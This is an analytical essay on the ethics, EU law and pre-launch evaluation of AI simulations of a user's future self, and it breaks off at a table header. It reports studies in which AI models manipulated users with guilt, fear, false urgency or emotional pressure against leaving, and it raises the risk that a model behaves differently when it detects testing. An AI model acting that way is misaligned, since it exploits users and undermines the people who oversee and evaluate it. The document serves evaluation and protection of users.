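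The emotion a simulation evokes should be proportionate to how likely and how serious the outcome is, and to how much the user's decision affects it. The sad face doesn't meet this standard, and neither does the insurer's sickroom scene if the user sees it alone. A frightening picture can meet it if the harm really is frightening and likely, as it may be for a heavy smoker.

Before the simulation starts, the operator should also tell the user who made it, what they hope she will do, and what they have left out. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose telling users that they are seeing "one possible future, not a prediction", and disclosing when a system shows only one option. The first notice alone wouldn't be enough for the career advocate, because it doesn't reveal that the designer chose the happy version.

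People skim notices, so a separate check is whether a user who understands in detail how the simulation works on her would still accept it, and whether it would still have some effect. Sunstein thinks the mark of manipulation is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. In an example from Susser and colleagues, a man plans an evening of drinking that he himself thinks he should avoid. His friends find out and post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he decides not to drink. He has decided well by his own standards, but he would feel manipulated if he found out why the articles were there. This check isn't enough by itself, because a person can fully understand a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

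The pressure account explains why the user needs to be free to refuse. Skipping the simulation, stopping it or deciding against its advice should be as easy as going along with it, and the older self shouldn't plead or seem hurt. This matters more if she talks to it for months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that users may become attached to an AI-generated future self, and saying no could then feel like letting somebody down. They also recommend letting users flag, regenerate or rewrite anything about the older self that seems wrong.

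Finally, the operator shouldn't gain at the user's expense. A bank may earn a fee from a pension that suits a customer. It fails this check if it earns more by steering her to a more expensive pension than she would have chosen from a plain comparison. People can manipulate each other with good intentions, so harm isn't what makes an influence manipulative, but it makes manipulation worse. A conflict of interest also gives the operator a motive to fail the other five checks. Sunstein finds objections to manipulation stronger when the manipulator's motives are more self-interested.

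The bank could fix its message by asking the customer first, signing it in its own name, stating the fee and comparing the pension with other uses of the money, such as paying off a mortgage. If this ordinary bank letter sold far fewer pensions than the message from her "future self", the bank should ask whether the extra customers had bought a product that suited them or had trusted the message because it seemed to come from themselves.

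### Objections to the criteria

Every speaker selects facts and hopes to move the listener, so a sceptic could say that all persuasion would fail these checks. But although a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, that doesn't entitle him to choose whichever order gets him his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a choice to deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door of a crowded train, where some bumping is inevitable.

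The criteria allow speakers to be emotional and to take sides. A friend who loves being a doctor can warmly recommend the career to a student, who will allow for his being one person with his own tastes. A simulation in her own voice removes that cue, so its designer has to tell her what she would otherwise have known. Some advertising would also fail the criteria, such as a commercial that uses a glamorous couple to suggest that a car will make its owner attractive. That is a reason to be suspicious of such advertising rather than of the criteria.

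Another objection is that a good result excuses manipulation. In one version of the Irving and Tonya story, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that he does nothing wrong on balance, but that an honest way to help would have been better. Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* also treats the question of when manipulation might be justified as separate from what it is and what is wrong with it.

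A clinic that shows a smoker an exaggerated picture of the damage to his face could argue that he lives longer as a result. But the exaggeration is unjustified if an accurate picture would also work, and the clinic can't know whether it would without trying one. The clinic also can't be sure in advance that the exaggeration will help, as the schools that lent out simulated babies discovered. And if the smoker finds out, he may stop believing the clinic's accurate warnings. Sunstein accepts that, if welfare is all that counts, a rule against manipulation can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person. A clinic might meet both conditions, but a company selling pensions has an obvious reason to put its own interests first.

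The strongest objection to calling vivid simulation manipulation is that the user may ask for it. A smoker, for example, might want an app to show him his aged face whenever he is about to buy cigarettes. Noggle wouldn't call this manipulation if the app only strengthens a desire that the smoker already thinks he has most reason to act on. He likewise regards it as therapy, not manipulation, when a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement.

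Exaggeration is less objectionable if the smoker asked the app for it, much as a magician's deception is when the audience has consented to it. But he will discount the picture if he remembers his request, and believe something false if he has forgotten it. It would be safer for the app to show him an accurate picture when he finds it hardest not to smoke.

His request also covers only the goal he named and the method he understood. He hasn't consented to the app's owner using his simulated older self to sell him nicotine patches, even if the patches would help him quit.

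## Consent, disclosure and legal limits

A user's request for a simulation counts as consent only if the operator has explained it well enough. Even a good explanation isn't sufficient for people who can't easily say no. The law also sets limits.

### What to tell the user

Before the student talks to her older self as a teacher, she might read this:

"You told us you want to keep up your teacher training. A computer program will now speak as you, 30 years older. It can't predict how your life will go. It made up the events it will describe, and we told it to play a teacher who is glad of her choice. Your college pays for this service and would like you to stay on the course. Two other companies will process your photo and voice. We'll delete everything, including the copy of your voice, 30 days after you finish. You can stop at any time by pressing the red button."

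The notice takes less than a minute to read, and she couldn't have discovered most of what is in it. She learns that the goal is hers but that the college also has an interest in it, and that the simulation ended happily because the instructions required it, not because that outcome was predicted.

If a session uses virtual reality, the operator should also tell participants that it may affect how they feel and act after they take off the headset, and that researchers don't yet know all the risks, especially those of long or repeated use. A general warning like this doesn't reveal what a trial is measuring. Patients also need to know how good the evidence is, since they may assume that a new technology works better than an older treatment.

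A participant's face, voice and life story can identify them even after the operator removes their name. For their virtual reality trial with people at risk of depression, Webb and van Gelder plan to store participants' answers under an ID number and keep the recordings separately, on an encrypted server. Participants may take home a copy of their recordings if they wish, and the researchers warn them that keeping it private is their own responsibility.

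A company may turn what a user provides into new material, such as an aged face, a cloned voice and invented memories. If she asks it to delete her data, it should delete this material as well as the original photo and recording. It should ask her separately before using any of this data to train a model or advertise a product. A headset may also record her movements and gaze, which can reveal who she is and what interests her.

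The stop button should end the conversation at once, without a farewell from the simulated older self. Afterwards, the operator should remind the user which events in the simulation were made up, and give her a way to delete the material and contact a person.

Researchers have taken similar precautions with much more disturbing content. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* describes an experiment with 287 psychology students, 148 of whom went through simulated suicide scenarios. The researchers reminded them throughout that they could stop. At the end, they gave everyone an exercise to lift their mood, assessed their risk of suicide and explained the study.

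### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

People can be moved by a simulation without believing in it, so a user who is repeatedly told that her older self is a program may still feel that she is talking to herself. At the edge of a virtual pit, people's hearts beat faster even though they know the floor is solid. People who talked to AI-generated future selves reported feeling closer to their futures, even though they had supplied the material for the simulation. However, those experiments didn't compare people who knew the designer's instructions with people who didn't, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain after full disclosure.

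An experiment on defaults offers some indirect evidence about disclosure. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. One option was already selected. The researchers told some people about this default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

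A pre-selected option is much less emotional than a conversation with oneself, so the result may not apply to simulations. If it does, designers can't justify secrecy by saying that honesty would ruin the simulation. They also can't assume that a user who has read the notice is safe from undue influence.

Timing can reduce the conflict between disclosure and immersion. The operator can give the full explanation beforehand, keep a small label on the screen during the conversation, and add reminders at natural breaks. If the user sincerely asks whether something really happened, the program should drop the role and answer.

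### When refusing is costly

A convicted offender may suspect that declining a session with his simulated future self will hurt his chances of release. Staff can tell him that it won't, but he has no way to check. Researchers can reduce the pressure by hiding the list of participants from anyone who decides on release, and by offering people who decline something equally useful. If a prison made the sessions compulsory, it could no longer assume that they served a goal the offender endorsed.

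Employees face a milder version of this problem. An employer that offers a pension simulation should have an outside provider run it and report only totals to the employer. The provider should not report totals for teams so small that the figures would reveal who refused.

A child needs a parent's permission to take part, but that permission shouldn't override the child's wish to stop. Children may find it harder than adults to understand that an older self who knows so much about them is invented. A 13-year-old's plans change quickly, so a designer needs a good reason to show her one fixed version of herself at 40.

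People recovering from addiction may agree to a session while they are craving a drug and desperate for anything that might help. Asking for their consent on two separate days gives them a chance to reconsider. If the simulation shows them a damaged older version of themselves, someone should be with them when it ends.

### Screening, monitoring and stopping

Webb and van Gelder's protocol is a useful model for protecting people at higher risk. They plan to recruit 60 people aged 18 to 24 in Freiburg, Germany, who have at least mild symptoms of depression. Depression makes it harder to imagine a detailed, positive future, and the researchers hope virtual reality can supply some of the detail. For the same reason, an unhappy older self could harm these people more than others.

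All participants first work with a therapist on a plan for coping with difficult moments, and list things that make life worth living. Forty of them then have two sessions in virtual reality. In one, they meet a distressed version of themselves from a week in the future and use the plan to comfort it. An experimenter changes the future self's face to neutral after two comforting statements and to slightly happy after three or more. In the other session, they visit a time ten years ahead and describe a good event from their list as if it had already happened.

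Participants choose what to hope for, whereas the designers of many AI-generated future selves chose the happy ending. The recovering face is more questionable, because its recovery depends on how many statements the participant makes. Participants should learn afterwards that a person controlled the face, or they might take its recovery as proof that their plan works.

Applicants first answer a depression questionnaire and a question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers exclude anyone who gives the most severe answer to that question, and anyone with a history of epilepsy. People with less severe suicidal thoughts can take part. *Cerina* describes a trial of an anxiety app that had a stricter rule. Its researchers excluded all 26 students who reported suicidal thoughts and referred them to a university support team. Seven of them never responded to the team.

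The stricter rule makes sense for an app that people use alone, but the Freiburg trial has a trained therapist in the room. A trial that excludes everyone with suicidal thoughts also can't show whether a simulation is safe for them. Under either rule, operators shouldn't assume that a referral means someone got help.

The Freiburg participants answer questions about suicidal thoughts at the start, before each virtual reality session, and one week and three months after the last session. In the laboratory, the therapist reads the answers immediately and checks them in an interview. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts makes a safety plan, which includes making their surroundings safer, and can talk to a licensed psychologist. If the therapist judges the risk significant, she contacts the psychologist herself. The consent form warns participants that she may call the emergency services in a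 crisis.

The follow-up questionnaires are online, so no therapist is present to notice a worrying answer. *Cognitive Behavioral Immersion for Depression* describes automatic alerts that could help. In that trial, the team sent crisis resources and a more detailed questionnaire to anyone who scored 2 or more on the question about suicide, and anyone who scored high on the second questionnaire had a video interview. The team also contacted people whose depression or anxiety score rose by at least 20% in a week, if the total was 15 or more. No serious adverse events occurred, although one person in the virtual reality group needed two interviews.

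Webb and van Gelder will pause their trial after two serious adverse events in a row and decide whether to continue. If they suspect the trial caused an unexpected event, they will report it to an ethics committee within 15 days. They can proceed to a larger trial if at least 85% of participants remain at the one-week follow-up. If between 60% and 85% remain, they will make changes first, and if fewer than 60% remain, they will stop unless they can fix the problem.

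Those conditions concern recruitment, attendance, and how participants and staff rate the sessions. None limits how many participants may get worse. An operator should set such a limit before starting, for example by agreeing to suspend the simulation if its users get worse more often than a comparison group by a stated margin. A company with thousands of users shouldn't wait for a second serious event if the first was plausibly its fault.

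### What EU law requires operators to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide conversational AI systems to make sure people know they are talking to AI. The 2026 amendment to the Act left that duty's start date unchanged, but gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026, now past, to start marking generated content in a form that other software can detect.

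According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice at the start telling users they are interacting with an AI is usually enough. Reminders are likely needed in sensitive or immersive settings, when users are vulnerable, when the system gives financial or health advice, and when people may become attached to it. A sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count as a notice, and neither does calling the program an "assistant". Notices for children must be easy for them to understand.

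Providers can skip the notice if it's obvious that the user is dealing with AI. A student who has just uploaded her photo and recorded her voice may find it obvious, but the Commission interprets the exception narrowly. For example, it says that realistic avatars and voices in virtual reality still require a notice.

The marking duty covers substantial changes to a face and realistic speech in a particular person's voice, so it will often apply to an AI-generated future self. A company that uses such a video may also have to label it visibly as a deep fake if viewers could think it is real. The Commission's definition of a deep fake includes people who don't exist but plausibly could, which might cover the student at 50.

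The user must also be told if the older self infers her emotions from her face or voice. The Act treats such systems as high-risk and prohibits them in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions. A company that breaks the disclosure rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

The EU AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, so a university may have fewer legal duties than a company using the same software, though research ethics still apply. A company can comply fully with Article 50 without telling a student that the script for her simulated older self rules out failure, or disclosing who wrote it. Operators therefore need to give a fuller notice than the Act requires.

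### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the EU AI Act have banned some manipulation since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the ban means.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as a message flashed too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and deceptive techniques mislead people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a technique can count even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it.

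The technique must also materially distort behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission contrasts this with lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. A system can appeal to emotions and stay outside the ban if it is transparent and gives accurate information.

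Finally, the changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the people affected are. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) has the same distortion and harm requirements as Article 5(1)(a), but it requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, rather than use a particular technique. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* repeats an example from the guidelines, in which a therapeutic chatbot exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The list doesn't include being a prisoner or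 an employee, although Article 5(1)(b) might cover prisoners or employees who are poor. Article 5(1)(a) can protect people with other vulnerabilities.

Commentators disagree about whether the ban requires intent. In *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), Privacy World interprets part of the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm, a reading that might permit hidden manipulation for the user's benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban can apply without any intent, unless the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The second reading fits the Act better because the Act refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

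Suppose a lender uses payment data to find people who are behind on their rent. It video-calls them with their own aged face, which says in their own voice that one of the lender's loans saved their home and that the offer ends in ten minutes. The loan costs 10% a month, which the face doesn't mention. If a borrower repays nothing for a year, a debt of €1,000 grows to

1,000 × 1.1^12 = €3,138

Compare this with a savings page that shows the student a neutral picture of her older face, at her request, next to the fee and the effect on her current income. Applying the elements to both gives:

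| Element | Lender's call | Savings page |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | False testimony, false urgency and a hidden price | A labelled picture and accurate figures |
| Material distortion | People take a loan they would have refused if they had known its cost | She may save more, but she can see what it costs her |
| Significant harm | Debt that could cost them their home | Unlikely, if she can lower her contribution next month |
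| Vulnerability | The lender targets people short of money | The page exploits none |
| Likely verdict | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |

Telling borrowers that the face is AI-generated wouldn't save the lender, because complying with Article 50 doesn't make a prohibited system lawful.

The bank's message signed "your future self" is harder to judge. It can count as wrong on all four philosophical accounts of manipulation, but the ban also requires significant harm. Suppose the message steers the student to a pension with a fee half a percentage point higher than a rival's. On €10,000, that's about €50 in the first year. If the money would grow by 4% a year in the cheaper pension and 3.5% in the dearer one, then after 40 years the difference is

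10,000 × (1.04^40 − 1.035^40) ≈ €8,400

That is about 18% of what she would have had. Cumulative effects count under the guidelines, so a regulator could argue that the harm is significant. The bank could reply that she was free to switch at any time.

The ban doesn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. But if a clinic's simulation counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

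### Consumer law and developers' rules

Consumer law can cover cases that the ban misses. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, regulators needn't prove that a practice distorted anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to influence an average consumer's decision. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. An American bank could break this rule if its simulation of a customer's older self spoke as a satisfied customer and left out the fee, even if each customer lost little.

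The companies that develop the underlying models publish rules about manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids its models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Operators can give Claude a persona, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests or to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

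These rules describe how the developers want their models to behave, but models may not always follow them. A model playing an older self may be unable to tell that its script leaves out important facts. An operator that wants its simulation to describe failure honestly has to write that into the instructions.

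## Evaluating an AI system that uses vivid simulation

An operator that has written careful instructions and an honest notice may still not know how its system affects people. Suppose a bank plans to launch a savings assistant. Customers will talk to an AI-generated older version of themselves about whether to put spare money into a pension or pay off their mortgage early. Before launch, the bank or a regulator needs to know how often the assistant tries to manipulate customers and how much it changes what they do.

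### How often systems manipulate, and how well it works

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. About a third then talked to a model instructed to use techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another third talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read cards that favoured one option. Afterwards, people could commit some of their own bonus money to their choice.

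The researchers scored the model's replies only in the policy experiments. They found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for such techniques, and in 8.8% when the model was only given a goal. Yet the two versions often didn't differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change, but may not have caused it. In the finance experiments, both versions led more people than the cards did to stake their bonus. The researchers detected no such difference in the other two areas. A bank therefore can't rely on results from testing the same model in a health app.

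Their measure of success also includes people convinced by honest arguments. To find out what manipulation adds, the bank would need a comparison group that heard an honest case for the same option.

An assistant that tries to manipulate people more often may change fewer decisions. Suppose one assistant tries to manipulate customers in 30% of conversations and changes the decisions of 2% of those customers, while another tries in 5% of conversations and changes 20%. Per 1,000 conversations, the first makes 300 attempts and changes 6 decisions, while the second makes 50 attempts and changes 10. The second does more damage if the decisions matter equally, but the first makes more attempts, and trying to manipulate someone can be wrong even when it fails.

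*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures only how models reply. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour, such as praising the developer's own products or feigning friendship to keep the user talking. The models showed such behaviour in 48% of conversations on average. Because the prompts were adversarial, that isn't the rate in ordinary use.

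*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models support people's ability to shape their own futures. It used 500 prompts for each of six behaviours, and another language model marked the replies. Models scored an average of 39% for leaving important decisions to the user and 33% for keeping social boundaries. When asked to make a major life decision, a typical model expressed reluctance but still made a recommendation.

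Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding "value manipulation", where they scored 25%. That test gives the user an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and checks whether the model steers them towards something conventional like money. The result is weak evidence of whether a savings assistant would talk someone into wanting a pension. The marks each reply should get are also debatable. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, they agreed with one another less than the marking model agreed with their average rating.

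Both benchmarks use single exchanges and models that are now out of date. Scores can also fall from one model generation to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. The bank should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in real use. The bank should therefore test the complete product with messages that real customers might write. After launch, it should ask customers for permission to compare a sample of their conversations with the test results.

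### How persuasive current systems are

The benchmarks can't measure how readily people are persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

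The AI kept its advantage over the debaters even after they were coached. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests that it came from supplying more information. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

Some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A bank that switches to another supplier's model may therefore make its assistant more persuasive even if the script stays the same.

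People might be much harder to influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasion seen in studies isn't carrying over to the real world.

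The bank can take little reassurance from the covert result. A customer who uses the assistant has come to discuss her savings, so her conversation resembles the study's open one. But she can still ignore the assistant, whereas the researchers assigned people to the persuasive conversation.

Skill at political persuasion may not carry over to personal habits. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why talking to AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was much smaller when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, but about as large as usual when the AI supplied relevant facts without trying to persuade. A smoker already knows most of the relevant facts and has to act on them every day, whereas a donor only has to act once.

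Choosing a pension is more like the donation, since it happens once and many customers don't know the fees. The bank should therefore expect its assistant to influence that choice more than it would influence months of exercise. The customer's own face and voice could add to the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

None of this research tests a complete vivid simulation of someone's future. The bank can do so by running the tests below in order. Some use methods from published experiments. The others are proposals adapted from related work, and specialists may have better versions.

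### Swapping the operator's goal

The bank writes 200 customer profiles and runs each through three versions of the assistant. One version is told that the bank earns more from pensions, another is told that it earns more from early mortgage repayments, and the third is told nothing about earnings. Readers who don't know which version produced a conversation record which option the assistant favoured. If the assistant favours an option more often when told that it earns the bank more, the advice serves the bank's interests. The favoured option can also change by chance, so the bank should run one version twice to see how often this happens.

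This test is a proposal, but researchers have swapped an AI's goals to study persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially move average belief in either direction. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than did those who heard the case against it. The bank therefore can't judge from customers' ratings whether its assistant is serving them.

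Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction would protect pension customers less, because the assistant could follow it and still leave out the fee.

Removing the goal doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with an AI and gave opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, opinion moved by −0.96 points when the AI was instructed to argue for one side and by 0.38 when it was instructed to argue for the other. It also moved by −0.37 when the AI had no side to argue. The bank's evaluation should therefore include customers who don't use the assistant at all.

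### Comparing one-sided with balanced simulation

The life-choice experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues supplies a method for measuring the steering effect, although not a precise result. About 7 of the 38 people who met only option A's older self switched to A, against 3 of 37 in the control group, so:

Steering effect = 18.4% − 8.1% = 10.3 points

Standard error = √(0.184 × 0.816 / 38 + 0.081 × 0.919 / 37) = 7.7 points

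95% interval = 10.3 ± 1.96 × 7.7 = −4.8 to 25.4 points

If 10,000 bank customers reacted in the same way, a one-sided simulation might increase the number choosing the pension by about 2,500 or reduce it by about 500. The estimate would have halved if two of the seven people who switched had not done so. To measure the effect to within 5 percentage points, the bank would need about 345 people per group.

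Comparing the one-sided group with a control group also combines the effect of having a conversation with the effect of hearing only one side. Comparing it with the balanced group isolates the second effect. In the balanced group, 8 of 38 people switched to A, and movement towards A was 2.6 percentage points lower among people who met only A's older self. The interval for this difference runs from −21 to 15 points, so this comparison is even less conclusive.

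The bank should randomly assign volunteers to meet the simulated older self who chose the pension, the one who paid off the mortgage, or both. It should compare the groups' final choices rather than count how many people switched, so that movement away from an option is measured too. The choices can be hypothetical, and anyone who met only one older self should meet the other before making a real choice.

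### Judging changed minds

More people changed their choice in the balanced group than in the control group, but that alone doesn't show whether the simulation helped. Suppose two savings assistants each change the minds of 34 customers in 100. Most of the 34 using the first reconsidered because it reminded them how much interest their mortgage charges, while most of those using the second changed their minds because they preferred the simulated older self with the nicer house. A low rate of changed choices is just as ambiguous, because customers may have ignored useful information or may have chosen well to begin with.

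The bank could also test whether volunteers respond to an option's merits by showing half of them a pension with triple the usual fee and keeping everything else the same. If volunteers are weighing the options, fewer should choose the pension at the higher fee. If both groups choose the pension at the same rate, the older self is probably persuading them for reasons unrelated to the pension's value. This test is also a proposal, and the bank should tell the volunteers who saw the false fee what the real one is afterwards.

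### Disclosing the design and testing again

The bank should then repeat the comparison with customers who have read the assistant's instructions. It could model this test on *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot was instructed to use facts and evidence, and to hide its aim of persuading people. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the bot's instructions.

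Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone in all three groups already knew they were talking to AI. A bank that satisfies Article 50 of the EU AI Act with a similar label shouldn't expect the label to protect customers from persuasion.

People learned that the bot had orders to conceal its purpose, which could have made them distrust accurate facts, so the halved effect doesn't prove that the lost half was due to manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of revealing those orders from the effect of revealing the goal or the method. An honest savings assistant would have no such orders to reveal, so the bank would have a harder time attributing a large drop to something other than manipulation.

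A reminder just before the customer chooses might also help. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning.

### Checking whether the system follows its instructions

Showing customers the instructions is misleading if the assistant doesn't follow them. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited a career-reflection agent built on GPT-4o, an older model, in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, released in September 2026 for a 2027 conference. In the original trial, young adults spent four days choosing a career goal and planning for it, either with the agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, agent users ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

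The auditors examined all 17,930 turns from 185 people's conversations. Two people coded a sample, and language models that agreed well with them coded the rest. In the larger study, the agent kept to its two-sentence limit in 72% of replies. It had instructions to ask gently challenging questions and not to approve automatically of whatever people said, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns and challenged them in only 1.2%.

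Praise had no detectable link to how people fared, but demands for a decision were associated with more career doubt at the end. Each additional standard deviation of demands went with 0.25 standard deviations more doubt, after adjustment for initial doubt, age and gender. The agent almost always asked again when someone declined to choose.

The demands may not have caused the doubt. Hesitant people drew more demands and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. The association was also the only one of 32 to remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was weaker and not significant in the smaller study. More doubt isn't always a bad result, since some people should reconsider their plans.

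Still, limiting the demands has little downside. Nepal and colleagues recommend accepting a refusal to decide and writing instructions that someone can check against a transcript. For example, the bank could forbid praise in any reply that asks for a decision, then count how often the assistant breaks the rule.

### Comparing portrayed futures with base rates

A base rate is how often something happens to people in a similar position. The bank can generate 20 older selves for the same customer and record how each one's retirement turned out. Suppose that 70% of people with her income and savings retire comfortably. If the assistant produced comfortable retirements at that rate, the chance of getting 20 in a row would be

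0.7^20 = 0.0008

Twenty happy endings would therefore be strong evidence that the assistant is too optimistic. This proposed test needs no customers, whereas measuring the steering effect takes hundreds.

Choosing the comparison group is harder than the arithmetic. The bank could compare the customer with everyone her age or only with people who save as much as she does, and today's pensioners may be a poor guide to retirement in 30 years. The bank should publish the group it chose and show how the result changes with another reasonable group. Even if the 20 stories together match the statistics, a customer who hears only one needs to know how likely that outcome is.

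### Asking about endorsement and regret

In the next proposed test, customers fill out the form on which they recorded their goals again after eight weeks, without seeing their earlier answers. The bank then asks whether they would make the same choice again, and whether they would have used the assistant if they had known its instructions. It should ask a comparison group the corresponding questions, because people also regret choices they made without AI.

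Regret should count for more than satisfaction, since a customer might have been equally content with the other option. The bank should also look for cancelled contributions, which don't depend on what customers say about themselves.

Missing answers can make the results look better than they are. If 60 of 100 customers reply and 54 of them would choose the same again, the bank could report 90%. But anywhere from none to all of the other 40 might also choose the same again, so the true share lies between 54% and 94%.

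### Checking vulnerable subgroups

An assistant that is safe on average can still harm particular customers. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India often responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. The bank should therefore look at subgroups, although neither study provides a test for vulnerable savers.

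The bank could start with invented profiles that differ only in income, debt or health, and check whether the older self becomes more frightening or less ambitious. It should then test willing customers from each group it is worried about, with someone on hand to help. If none of 50 customers in debt comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1%, the bank would need about 300 such customers with no cases. Customers in debt may make up a small part of an ordinary trial, so the bank will usually have to recruit them separately.

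### Testing dependence and ease of leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a method for testing how a system reacts when people try to leave. A language model chatted briefly with six companion apps and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. For example, they suggested that the user was leaving too soon or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

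The researchers then measured whether the pressure kept people talking. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 people said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds, and those the chatbot begged not to leave stayed for 42.

Curiosity and anger helped to explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment didn't. The researchers coded messages from people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, and 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to go. A bank therefore shouldn't treat longer conversations as a sign that customers are benefiting.

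The bank can send its assistant 200 goodbyes and count the replies that make it harder to leave. It should do the same with refusals, such as "I've decided not to save more", because the simulated older self could also make a customer feel guilty about rejecting its advice.

Dependence takes longer to detect. One proposal is to pause the assistant for two weeks for a random half of the regular users who have agreed to this in advance. The bank would compare the two groups' savings and distress, and ask whether customers felt able to make decisions without the older self. Frequent use alone doesn't show dependence, because someone close to retirement may have a lot to plan.

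### A sample scorecard

The bank should set its standards before it sees any results. The standards and results below are invented, and a real bank would have to justify its standards. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Test | Standard | Result | Verdict |
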